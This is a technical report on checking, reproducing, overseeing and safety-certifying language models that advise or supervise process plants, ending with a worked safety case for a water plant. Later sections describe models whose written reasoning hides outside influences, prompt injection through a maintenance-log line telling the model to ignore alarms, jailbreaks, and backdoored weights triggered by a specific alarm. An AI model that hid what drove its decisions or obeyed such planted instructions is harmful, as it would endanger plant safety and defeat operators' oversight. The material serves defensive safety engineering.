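| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional controller | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The method worked, but it mostly proved that the models were unsafe. Three of the five were certain to run out of fuel, and four were almost certain to fall through the ice. Gross and colleagues did not try to find the best prompts, so better ones might improve these results.

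Mistral's perfect score on the ice is misleading. Its Markov chain had only 4 states and 10 transitions, which is what a model that always tries to move up would produce. The edge of the grid blocks that move, so such a model slides back and forth along the top row forever, never falling in but never reaching the goal. A supervisor that kept the example vessel permanently shut down would also pass a safety check, so engineers need a second formula to check whether the plant does its job.

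DeepSeek's result of zero in Taxi also needs careful interpretation, because the parser could not use two of the model's replies. The result depends on the model, the prompt and the parser, so engineers would have to repeat the check after changing any of them.

The number of parameters does not enter into this method directly. The time it takes is roughly

time = reachable states × time per answer.

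The smallest of the five models tested, DeepSeek-R1, was the slowest to check because it is a reasoning model, although small models usually answer faster. It took 15,276 seconds, or more than four hours, to cover 17 states in the ice task, while Gemma 3n E4B covered 17 states in 3 seconds. Among these five models, the amount of reasoning mattered far more than size. The study did not include a large model, so it can't show whether one would be harder to check or safer.

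### From a grid of ice to a plant

The largest Markov chain in the study had 691 states and took 678 seconds, or about a second per state. A Markov chain for a plant would have many more states.

Pressure, temperature and level are continuous, so engineers have to round them before they can list states. Rounding the vessel's pressure to 0.01 bar between 2.5 and 4.0 bar gives 151 values. With 100 values each for temperature, level and vent position, there are 151 million combinations, and checking them all at one second each would take almost five years. The model's choices would make many of them unreachable. Coarser rounding would reduce the number further, but it treats conditions that behave differently as the same, so the proof may not hold for the real plant.

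The method also assumes that each decision depends only on the current state. A plant supervisor's input normally includes recent trends and its own earlier actions, so these have to be part of the state. If there are 1,000 rounded states, a prompt with the current reading and the two before it could take up to a billion forms. Delay adds more states. Du and Chan point out that a model's output is based on data from before it started its calculation, so the state has to include both the reading the model used and the plant's condition when the action takes effect.

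Free text makes a system even harder to verify, because any note an operator adds to the prompt, and any written reasoning the model carries into its next decision, is also part of the state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a ten-token note could take about 10⁴⁷ forms. A fixed prompt template and a short list of actions avoid this, but they also remove much of the flexibility that makes a language model attractive.

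Some tasks are narrow enough to check completely, including the main reactor test, where only the target power varied. If operators could request only targets between 0.5 and 1.5 in steps of 0.001, there would be 1,001 possible requests, fewer than the 2,000 runs Lee and colleagues carried out. Engineers could run every request through the simulator and know exactly which commands miss the target, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same request. Because the task is narrow, they could check a model with 100 times as many parameters in the same way, though it would take longer.

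A proof also depends on a correct plant model and a correct formula, and Dantas and colleagues consider specifying them the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models that translated ordinary language into a formal planning language got the meaning right only 24.8 to 34.2% of the time, so engineers could not safely leave the job to them. Unfamiliar faults are harder still, because the proof does not cover a fault, such as a stuck vent, that nobody included in the plant model.

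### Reproducing a past decision

After an incident, an investigator may want to give the model the same alarms again to see whether it makes the same decision. They could then change one reading to see whether the decision depended on it. Neither test can be done with only a log of the model's answers.

Reproducing an answer requires the same parameters, software and prompt. Greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, also helps because it removes deliberate randomness. Under these conditions, the answer can vary only because computer arithmetic is inexact.

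Computers round their results, however, so the order of a sum can change its total. With three significant digits,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 each time, but

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because 100.8 rounds to 101.

A graphics processor splits a long sum among parallel units and then combines the partial sums. The order in which it combines them can depend on the type of processor, the number of processors and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that all three can change a model's output even when the parameters, prompt and software are identical and decoding is greedy.

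Rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which one run chooses "eggs" and another chooses "butter", after which the rest of the text can diverge. A model supervising the example vessel might be similarly close to choosing either "temperature" or "feed". Longer reasoning creates more chances for such a change. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 (an invented rate), it would affect about 0.4% of 40-token answers but almost 10% of 1,000-token answers.

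Hosted models are especially prone to giving different results for the same input. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an argument by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that processors can give identical results when the batch of requests processed together is the same. Much of the variation arises because a server groups each request with whatever other customers have sent at that moment. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because this variation doesn't come from the random choice of tokens. A plant that runs its own server can keep the batch constant by processing one request at a time. It would also have to avoid software that lets the order of addition vary in order to run faster.

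Even then, if the processor fails after five years and the plant replaces it with a newer type, some old decisions may no longer be reproducible. The plant could keep a spare of the same type or use more precise arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic largely removed the problem. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 28 GB at 32 bits, twice as much as at 16 bits, and the processor has to read more data for every token. The 2026 work on processor types proposes a faster method that always adds numbers in the same order.

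Small size helps a little here. 32-bit arithmetic is more practical for a small model, and the model fits on a single processor. The 2025 tests suggest that using more processors may make outputs less repeatable.

Rounding can also undermine a proof about decisions. The method of Gross and colleagues queries the model for each state and assumes that the plant will later get the same answer. If engineers run the check on a workstation and install the model on a compact computer beside the reactor, a difference in rounding could change one token and lead to an action the proof did not cover. They should run the check on the same type of machine, with the same settings, as the plant will use.

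A supplier that keeps its model's parameters secret could still offer some evidence for an audit. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes zkGPT, which produces a cryptographic proof that an output came from a given model. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, producing a proof takes less than 25 seconds, but the method does not yet cover long answers. Such a proof would identify the model behind a decision, but it would not show that the decision was right or let an investigator rerun it with a different sensor reading.

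### Size or possession

Two models from earlier tests help separate the effect of size from the effect of holding the parameters. GPT-5 nano is cheap, but OpenAI runs it. A plant can't fix the model's parameters, software or batches, so it can't count on reproducing a decision or on a proof about the model's decisions staying valid. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but a plant with a big enough server could fix all three, replay old decisions and run the model on every state on a list.

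The claim that small models are easier to verify is mainly an argument for models that a plant holds itself, whatever their size. For audits and for proofs about decisions, whether the plant holds the model matters more than how big it is. Size mostly determines whether a site can afford to run the model and how long the checks take. Only proofs about the network itself depend directly on size, and a language model with 360 million parameters is already too big for those.

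## Who can oversee a model that runs on site

A plant that holds a model's parameters can replay the model's decisions, but someone at the plant has to do that work. The supplier does some of it when the model is hosted. Supporters and critics of local models disagree about whether a plant that runs its own model gains more oversight than it loses.

### Plant and supplier

| Task | Hosted large model | Small model on site |
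|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Supplier and plant | Plant |
| Notice misuse | Supplier across all its customers, plant on its own site | Plant |
| Notice drift | Mostly the plant | Plant |
| Change or withdraw the model | Supplier, for every customer at once | Plant, one site at a time |
| Fix a flaw | Supplier | Developer releases a new version, and each plant tests and installs it |

As with audits, these differences depend on who runs the model and not on its size.

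The main gain from running a model on site is control. The plant decides when to change the model or switch it off, and it needs no outside connection. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) adds that a cloud provider can see usage patterns even when a customer encrypts its data. However, the provider can upgrade a cloud model without updating each device.

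A plant that runs the model on site loses the supplier as a second overseer. If somebody with a stolen password keeps asking the model how to hold the example vessel just below its trip pressure, a supplier that has seen similar requests elsewhere might recognise the pattern, but a single plant has nothing to compare it with. Even so, a supplier would miss a lot. A request to raise the setpoint to 3.4 bar looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the state of the vent. A supplier would also struggle to notice drift, because it doesn't see whether the pressure fell after the model gave its advice.

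Fixing a model takes longer when each site runs its own copy. Suppose a company runs the same model at 40 plants and the model's developer discloses a flaw. If one engineer needs two days per plant to replay recorded faults and install the new version, the last plant will run the flawed model for 80 working days, or about four months. A supplier could correct a hosted model in a day, although this would also change a model that the plants had already tested.

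The scarcest resource may be people on site who understand the model. An engineer who knows the vent valve well may not know why the model's answers changed after a software update. The plant can hire a contractor to look after the model, but this brings back an outside party and possibly an outside connection.

### The operator's hardest cases

In either arrangement, a person at the plant still has to catch the model's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation makes this harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to program and leave the rest to people. Operators learn to control a process by controlling it, so their skill fades once a machine does it for them. But they still have to take over when something goes wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

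Bainbridge also argued that if a plant uses a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, the person checking it cannot reliably tell whether a particular decision is right.

Regulatory loops took over valve movements decades ago, but operators still practise diagnosis. A language model that handles abnormal situations would take over diagnosis too, so operators would get less practice at the skill they need to judge the model's proposals. A plant could preserve some of that skill with simulator training, or by having operators write down their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

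People also tend to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of scans when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to less than half. These figures may not carry over to running a plant, but experience did not fully protect the radiologists from bad advice.

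Rare errors make careful checking harder still. In the earlier example with invented rates, a supervisor made 4,380 decisions a year, and about 4 harmful proposals got past the validator. If an operator had to approve each proposal, about one in 1,000 would be harmful. Five crews sharing the work would each review almost 900 proposals a year and see, on average, less than one that was harmful.

The process itself limits how long a review can take:

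time for review = time to the hard limit − time the action needs to work − time for the model and validator.

The next table extends the earlier example of the stuck vent, where the action takes 5 minutes to work and the model answers in 102 seconds with reasoning or about 5 seconds without it. The faster rates of pressure rise are also invented, and the table leaves out the validator's time.

| Pressure rise per minute | Time to the limit | Review time, answer with reasoning | Review time, brief answer |
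|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 bar | 12 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 6.9 minutes |
| 0.08 bar | 7.5 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 0.10 bar | 6 minutes | None | 0.9 minutes |

A thousand tokens of reasoning is roughly 750 words, which takes about three minutes to read. Only the slowest fault leaves time to read them and then check the instruments. With 0.8 minutes, an operator can confirm that the proposal concerns the right vessel but can't diagnose the fault independently. In the fastest case, the only options are to let the model act alone, use a response engineers prepared in advance, or accept a trip. Requiring human approval, as the agencies advise, is therefore a real check only on faults that develop slowly, which engineers can identify in advance.

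### What the written reasoning reveals

Reading a model's reasoning helps an operator only if that reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful. But a model can write a plausible account of a heater fault when something else in the prompt led it to that diagnosis.

One way to test faithfulness is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had models track four letters through a series of swaps between boxes and write down every position after each swap. Xin replaced one written state with a wrong one and let the model continue. Among Qwen3 models with the usual post-training, the answer followed the altered state in 18% of cases at 0.6 billion parameters, 85% at 1.7 billion, 91% at 4 billion and almost 100% at 14 billion.

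Much of this trend reflects ability, because a model that can't track the letters can't follow an edit either. When Xin counted only the problems the smallest model had been tracking correctly, its figure rose to 44%, still far below the larger models. The figure also varied by model family, from 94% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 73% for a Llama model of the same size. These results all come from one artificial task, and Xin switched off Qwen3's longer thinking mode.

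The models in Xin's tests depended on their written steps, and after an error in those steps they returned to the correct track in at most 6% of cases. If a model at a plant miscopied a pressure reading early in its reasoning, the mistake would probably carry through to the proposed action, though an operator might spot it in the text.

Small models may be more transparent than large ones on easier questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its internal calculations, and compared its predictions with what a second language model could infer from the reasoning so far. On general-knowledge questions, the probe could often predict the final answer of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 near the start, while the text still read as if the answer were undecided. This mismatch was smaller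 in versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, especially in the first half of the reasoning. On difficult science questions, R1's text and its internal answer developed at nearly the same pace.

Both results make sense if reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer, as small models more often do. If so, an operator could learn more from the model's reasoning about a difficult fault than about a routine one, but nobody has tested this on plant faults. A plant that holds the model's parameters could also run its own probe, which a hosted model's customers normally can't do, though it would need a specialist to build one.

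Another kind of test checks whether the reasoning discloses an outside influence. Researchers add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and look at cases where the model switches to that answer. In a plant, the hint might be a colleague's note blaming the heater. Three studies used this method with different scores:

- Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer.
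- Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether a hint had changed the answer. Their score is √(share of influenced answers it catches × share of other answers it correctly leaves alone).
- Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, estimated how often a hint changed the answer without the model mentioning it.

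| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hint acknowledged (Young) | OLMo 7B: 57% | OLMo 32B: 81% |
| Detection score (Hase and Potts) | Qwen3 4B: 35% | Qwen3 235B: 35% |
| Hidden influence, lower is better (Yang and colleagues) | Qwen3 4B: 23% | Qwen3 30B: 16% |
| Hidden influence, lower is better (Yang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B: 23% | DeepSeek-R1 14B: 22% |

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models reason more faithfully. Across Young's 12 models, the number of parameters used per token explained only about 7% of the variation in faithfulness. Even the OLMo result depends on the scoring method, since Young's second method scored the smaller model higher, at 80% to 72%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites one earlier study in which faithfulness peaked at around 13 billion parameters and another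 in which larger models were generally more faithful.

Some of Young's findings are useful for models of any size. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers, so a plant should log the reasoning. The models acknowledged hints least often, 36% of the time, when the hint presented an answer as one they had given before. The prompt for a model supervising a plant usually includes the model's earlier actions, so the model could stick to an old diagnosis without its reasoning showing why.

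Plant operators who want quick answers will prefer short reasoning, which may reveal less. When Yang and colleagues tried eight ways of shortening or lengthening the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter model, longer answers tended to reveal more. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a milder effect. Training models to be brief mostly made their reasoning a worse guide to how they would answer related questions, but a monitor could still usually detect an outside influence.

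Plants can also train a model to disclose more. Hase and Potts raised their score from 35% to 61% for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 70% for the largest. The training hardly helped with hints against an answer, where the largest model's score rose only from 53% to 57%. A note that a pressure sensor is unreliable would be such a hint.

A second language model could read the reasoning when operators have no time to, but the one Yang and colleagues used raised too many false alarms. They estimate that in 31 to 59% of cases, depending on the model, it flagged reasoning that had not followed the hint.

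### Hidden instructions and altered models

Attackers can influence a language model by hiding instructions in the data it reads, a method called prompt injection. On the example vessel, someone could add a line to the maintenance log telling the model to ignore high-pressure alarms. Cutting the outside connection doesn't prevent this, because the line arrives with ordinary plant data.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested models against instructions hidden in web pages, and small models did worst. The attacks worked 4.2% of the time on small models, 1.2% on large ones, and 0.6% on medium-sized and closed-source ones. Small models also flagged only 4.8% of the attacks, compared with 25.1% for closed-source models. Some attacks on small models failed only because the model couldn't handle a long page, so the 4.2% figure probably understates their vulnerability.

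Other studies find no steady relationship between a model's size and its resistance to attack. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 42.5% against the 14-billion-parameter version and 27.1% against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *RIPA* (2026) tested language models that control robots, with only one model per size class. Its 70-billion-parameter model followed every type of injected instruction in every run, while its 8-billion-parameter model resisted one type.

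The largest test was a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability. The attacks differed too much to compare success rates between studies, and none of the tests involved a process plant. A plant should test its own model, and it can limit the damage from a successful attack with an interface that allows only a narrow set of actions.

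Users can also try to jailbreak a model by writing prompts that get around its safety training. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) cites evidence that small models are more vulnerable to this than large ones. Among small models, however, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found a negligible link between size and average attack success.

Shi and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to reason about suspicious requests by imitating a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then learned to use that reasoning only for the kinds of attack that had fooled them before, and to answer everything else directly. On one set of disguised harmful requests, this training reduced the attack success rate from 33–47% to 3–7%, while ordinary refusal training reduced it only to 13–23%.

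The second stage matters for a plant because it saves time. On harmless common-sense questions, the smallest model wrote an average of 317 tokens under a method that reasoned about every request, compared with 31 under EASE. At the speed Kubwimana and Huang measured for a model of that size, writing them would take about 7.6 seconds and 0.7 seconds, respectively.

These tests covered harmful requests to a chatbot. A model could pass them all and still cut the feed at the wrong moment, because a request to cut the feed doesn't look malicious. The training is more relevant to an advisory model that answers free-form questions, which someone might ask how to defeat a safety trip.

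Further training can unintentionally weaken these defences. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* reports that models were mostly 10 to 40% more robust before a later stage of preference training than after it. The 2025 survey also describes evidence that fine-tuning affects faithfulness more in small models than in large ones. A plant that fine-tunes a model on its valve records should therefore repeat the security and reasoning tests afterwards.

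An attacker with access to the plant's server could also replace the model's parameters. A quantised 7-billion-parameter model fits on a memory stick. The altered model might behave normally except when a certain alarm appears, so routine tests could miss the change. The usual defence is to store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and compare it with the installed file's fingerprint every time the model starts. This detects a later substitution, provided the attacker can't also change the stored fingerprint, but it doesn't show that the approved file was safe. With a hosted model, the supplier is responsible for protecting the parameters.

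### Watching a fleet of models

A company with models at 40 plants could do some of the monitoring a supplier would have done. Rüb and Gerhards propose a governance layer for this that covers a fleet of embedded agents, including small models on local computers and simpler devices that pass hard questions to the cloud. The layer logs what the agents do, helps engineers trace faults and enforces the company's policies. It keeps the same kind of audit trail whether a local model or a cloud command triggered an action. Their design also includes a hard-coded validator to block dangerous actions, such as overheating a boiler.

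Shared logs would make drift easier to notice. If the model at one plant began proposing feed cuts twice as often as identical copies elsewhere, a central team could investigate and perhaps find that the plant had fitted a larger vent valve. Comparing copies would not reveal a fault they all share.

Central control also has risks. Some plants don't allow operating data to leave the site, and those that export logs through a one-way link would need a separate route for policy updates. A mistaken policy could reach all 40 plants at once, so the company would have to introduce changes at a few plants first.

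The proposal is a design analysis with no empirical benchmarks. Rüb and Gerhards acknowledge that they have not tested the validator, and they leave a prototype of the governance layer to future work. They don't specify who would read the logs or who would have the authority to switch off a plant's model.

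## What evidence a safety assessor would need

Before a plant gives a language model any authority over its process, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In the process industries, this is largely the job of a functional safety assessor, an engineer independent enough of the project to refuse. The assessor doesn't have to settle whether small models are better than large ones in general, only whether one model on one machine can safely do one job. The disputes about training, size, checks, verification and oversight then become narrower questions:

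- Do the tests cover the conditions this plant will meet, including faults absent from the model's training?
- How often is this model wrong about this plant's faults, and would a rule table do as well?
- How many of this model's harmful proposals get past the validator?
- Do the proofs and replays apply to the exact file, settings and processor the plant will install?
- Who has the time, knowledge and authority to overrule the model, and what runs the plant if they switch it off?

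### Functional safety and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment acting correctly when needed. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Under both, engineers start from a hazard, such as the example vessel bursting. They define a safety function that prevents it, here opening the vent and the blowdown valve at 4.00 bar. They estimate how often the hazard would occur without that function and compare this with how often the company can accept it. The gap determines the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4.

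A SIL applies to the whole function, including sensor, logic and valve, so a language model can't have one of its own. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the probability of failure on demand. SIL 1 covers the range from 1 failure in 10 demands to 1 in 100, and each further level is ten times stricter. For functions that act more often or continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table shows how long a test would have to run without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a function meets the upper limit of each range.

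| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit as one failure in | Failure-free test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years | 342 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years | 3,420 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |

Under IEC 61511, engineers cannot assume that an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard, has dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours. The same limit would apply to a language model that adjusts setpoints through such a system, however well it performed in tests.

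### What a run of successes proves

If a system fails each trial with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of thumb applied earlier to the reactor runs, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For the 39 successes in 39 episodes that Alhazmi reports for Sonnet-5 at high effort, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 7.4%. A supervisor that failed in about one episode in 14 would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 39.

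The real bound on the failure rate is weaker, because the 39 episodes cover only 13 scenarios. If all three runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the bound would be 21%. For the five scenarios in which the plant needed rescuing, it would be 45%. Alhazmi also chose the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of the faults a real plant would have, and no statistical formula can correct for that. The reference controller had the same perfect record, but even that comparison is consistent with a difference of up to 9 percentage points in either direction.

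For failures over time, the bound is 3 divided by the number of failure-free hours. The 39 episodes together lasted 1,872 simulated hours, so they can't rule out a failure every 624 hours. A real plant would have fewer disturbances per hour than the simulation, and presumably fewer failures, but an engineer would need to know how often real faults occur to estimate how many fewer.

To show a rate below one in 100,000 hours, the test has to run for

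3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000 hours, or about 34 years,

without a failure. A single failure along the way would raise this to about 474,000 hours, or 54 years. Forty plants running the same model could collect 300,000 hours in about ten months, but only if nobody changed the model, somebody noticed every failure, and the plants differed enough for their results to be independent.

Simulation is much faster. At one decision every two hours, 300,000 hours contain 150,000 decisions, and an 8-billion-parameter model that takes 5.1 seconds for a brief answer could make them in about nine days. But a simulator produces only the faults engineers put into it, at the frequencies they guessed, so a successful run, though good evidence about the simulated plant, would be much weaker evidence about the real one.

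### Why assessors rely on architecture

Conventional safety software can't pass a 342-year test either, so IEC 61508 sets rules for how engineers develop it. The standard separates random hardware failures, such as a worn valve sticking, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification or design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can estimate random failure rates from maintenance records. Software failures are systematic, so the standard prescribes ways to prevent mistakes, including written requirements, reviews, and tests that engineers can trace back to each requirement. These methods become stricter at higher safety integrity levels.

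A language model fits this scheme badly because an engineer cannot trace a requirement such as "never cut the feed while the reactor is hot" to any line of its code. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence as a way of correcting faults, but marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

The assessor can instead give the model no credit for safety and treat it as a possible source of failure. Independent protection then has to handle the model's mistakes, and the operator needs to show only that the model doesn't trigger that protection too often. This is far easier to test. Showing that the model causes less than one demand a year on the protection takes three plant-years of operation without a demand, which three similar plants could accumulate in one year.

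The argument depends on the model and the protection not failing together. Both could fail if they share a pressure sensor, a power supply or a network, or if they rely on the same wrong limit set by an engineer. The protection also covers only the hazards somebody identified. The assessor still needs tests to find the others, but those tests no longer have to prove an extremely low failure rate on their own.

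### AI in functional safety standards

The main international document on this subject is the ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The water plant described below belongs to the second category. As the certification company Nemko points out, a technical report offers guidance and sets no mandatory requirements. A plant therefore cannot claim compliance with TR 5469 as it would with IEC 61511.

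Its successor, the TS 22440 series, is meant to supply requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508. Part 3 contains worked examples. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, and the draft can still change considerably. For now, an assessor has guidance on AI but no settled requirements for testing a language model.

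According to the UK standards body BSI, the series applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise stated, and includes specific detail on machine learning. It does not single out small or large models.

### The EU's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Its core requirements for these systems are binding but not yet in force. They include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that they are otherwise unchanged.

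Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. A plant that wants an independent judgement therefore has to get it through functional safety practice.

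It is harder to say whether a setpoint model is a safety component. The amended definition covers a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and also one whose failure endangers them. The provider decides the system's intended purpose, and a system used only to optimise performance doesn't count. But under the amended Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), such a system does count if its failure would endanger health and safety. A supplier therefore could not avoid the duties by selling a model as a way to save chlorine if a bad setpoint could send undisinfected water to customers.

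The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and came out in May, before the new definition took effect. They give examples for each kind of infrastructure. An AI pressure sensor in a water supply is high-risk, but a tool that predicts maintenance on a gas pipeline is not, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. A language model that advises an operator could easily flag an anomaly and support a shutdown decision in the same answer.

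The draft also limits the infrastructure category to operators that a government has designated "critical entities" under a separate directive, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a city's waterworks but fall outside the category at a small one nearby.

None of this depends on the number of parameters. One amended duty scales with the size of the provider's organisation, but smaller companies still have to reach the same level of protection. The Act separately uses training computation to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, which places additional duties on the developers of the very largest models.

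A water company that adapts an open model and makes it part of a high-risk system may become the provider, with all of a provider's duties, even if the model is small and runs on site. The amended Act requires a provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. An exemption from this requirement for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how a waterworks would get such an agreement from a developer whose model it had downloaded.

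### A safety case for a water plant

A safety case sets out why a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step of the argument. The example here is a small model that proposes setpoint changes at a drinking-water plant. All the figures in the example are invented, and a real case would use figures from the plant's own hazard analysis.

The plant adds chlorine to kill microbes and measures the residual, the chlorine left in the water after treatment. A PI loop adjusts the dosing pump to hold the residual at a setpoint of 0.9 milligrams per litre. Warm or dirty water uses up more chlorine, so operators sometimes change the setpoint. An 8-billion-parameter model on the plant's own server reviews the trends every 15 minutes and may propose a new setpoint, which a validator checks and an operator approves.

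Too little chlorine could let microbes reach customers, and too much could make the water harmful. A separate analyser, with its own logic and valve, stops water leaving the plant if the chlorine residual falls below 0.4 or rises above 2.0. Unlike the example vessel, the plant has no state that stays safe indefinitely, because its reservoir lasts ten hours, after which falling pressure could draw contamination into the pipes. The safety case therefore has to cover unnecessary trips as well as missed ones.

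The operating limits are:

- The model may propose setpoints only between 0.6 and 1.2, in steps of no more than 0.1.
- The plant accepts at most one change an hour, and never goes more than 0.2 from the default of 0.9 without a senior engineer's approval.
- Conventional software suspends the model if the two chlorine analysers disagree, if an analyser fails, or if the temperature, flow or cloudiness of the incoming water leaves the tested range.
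- The model has no connection to the dosing pump or the protective equipment.

If the software suspends the model, the setpoint moves back to 0.9 in steps and the PI loop keeps running. If the incoming water is unusual or an analyser has failed, 0.9 may be wrong too, so an alarm prompts an operator to take over the setpoint and test samples by hand. If the model's answer is late or unreadable, the current setpoint stays in place for up to an hour, and then the same fallback applies.

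The next step is to find out how good the protection has to be. Suppose the company accepts unsafe water leaving the plant once in 2,000 years, and existing causes trigger the protection once in 10 years. The permitted probability of failure on demand is

(1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) = 1 in 200,

which falls within SIL 2. If the model added one demand every two years, the total would be 0.6 demands a year and the protection could fail only once in 1,200 demands, which requires SIL 3. Adding an adviser that is supposed to save chlorine could thus force the company to buy better protective equipment.

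The company could avoid this by showing that the model causes few demands. Protection that fails once in 1,000 demands, at the strict end of SIL 2, would be enough for 0.5 demands a year, of which the model could cause 0.4. Showing from operating experience alone that the model causes no more than 0.4 a year would take 3 ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 plant-years without a demand. The range limit allows a quicker argument, because every setpoint the model can propose is well inside the protective limits. The top claim in the table, which is about chemistry and pumps, is therefore the most important.

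| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No permitted setpoint takes the water past a protective limit by itself | Dosing tests at 0.6 and 1.2, at the highest and lowest flows and with the dirtiest water in the tested range |
| The model cannot act outside its limits | Network inspection, conventional tests of the validator, and deliberate attempts to send forbidden commands |
| The protection works whatever the model does | Separate sensor, logic, valve and power supply, with regular tests that include switching off the model's server |
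| The model rarely proposes a harmful change | Recorded and simulated faults, each repeated, followed by months of live proposals that nobody acts on |
| Operators reject bad proposals in time | Trials with deliberately bad proposals, with response times recorded |
| The plant runs safely without the model | Forced suspensions at busy times and regular manual operation |
| The plant runs the version that engineers tested | A cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, plus records of the prompt, software and processor |

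If the model makes no harmful proposals across 300 independent faults, the upper bound on its rate of harmful proposals would be just below 1%. A single harmful proposal would raise that bound to about 1.6%. The assessor should also see each failure, since engineers can guard against one that recurs predictably, such as the model proposing to lower chlorine whenever an analyser drifts.

The claim about operators is probably the weakest. Even if they rejected all 60 bad proposals in a trial, their true miss rate could be as high as 5%, and they would be more alert in the trial than on an ordinary night shift. The assessor should ask whether the safety case still holds if operators approve everything. In this design it mostly does, because the range and rate limits restrict what they can approve.

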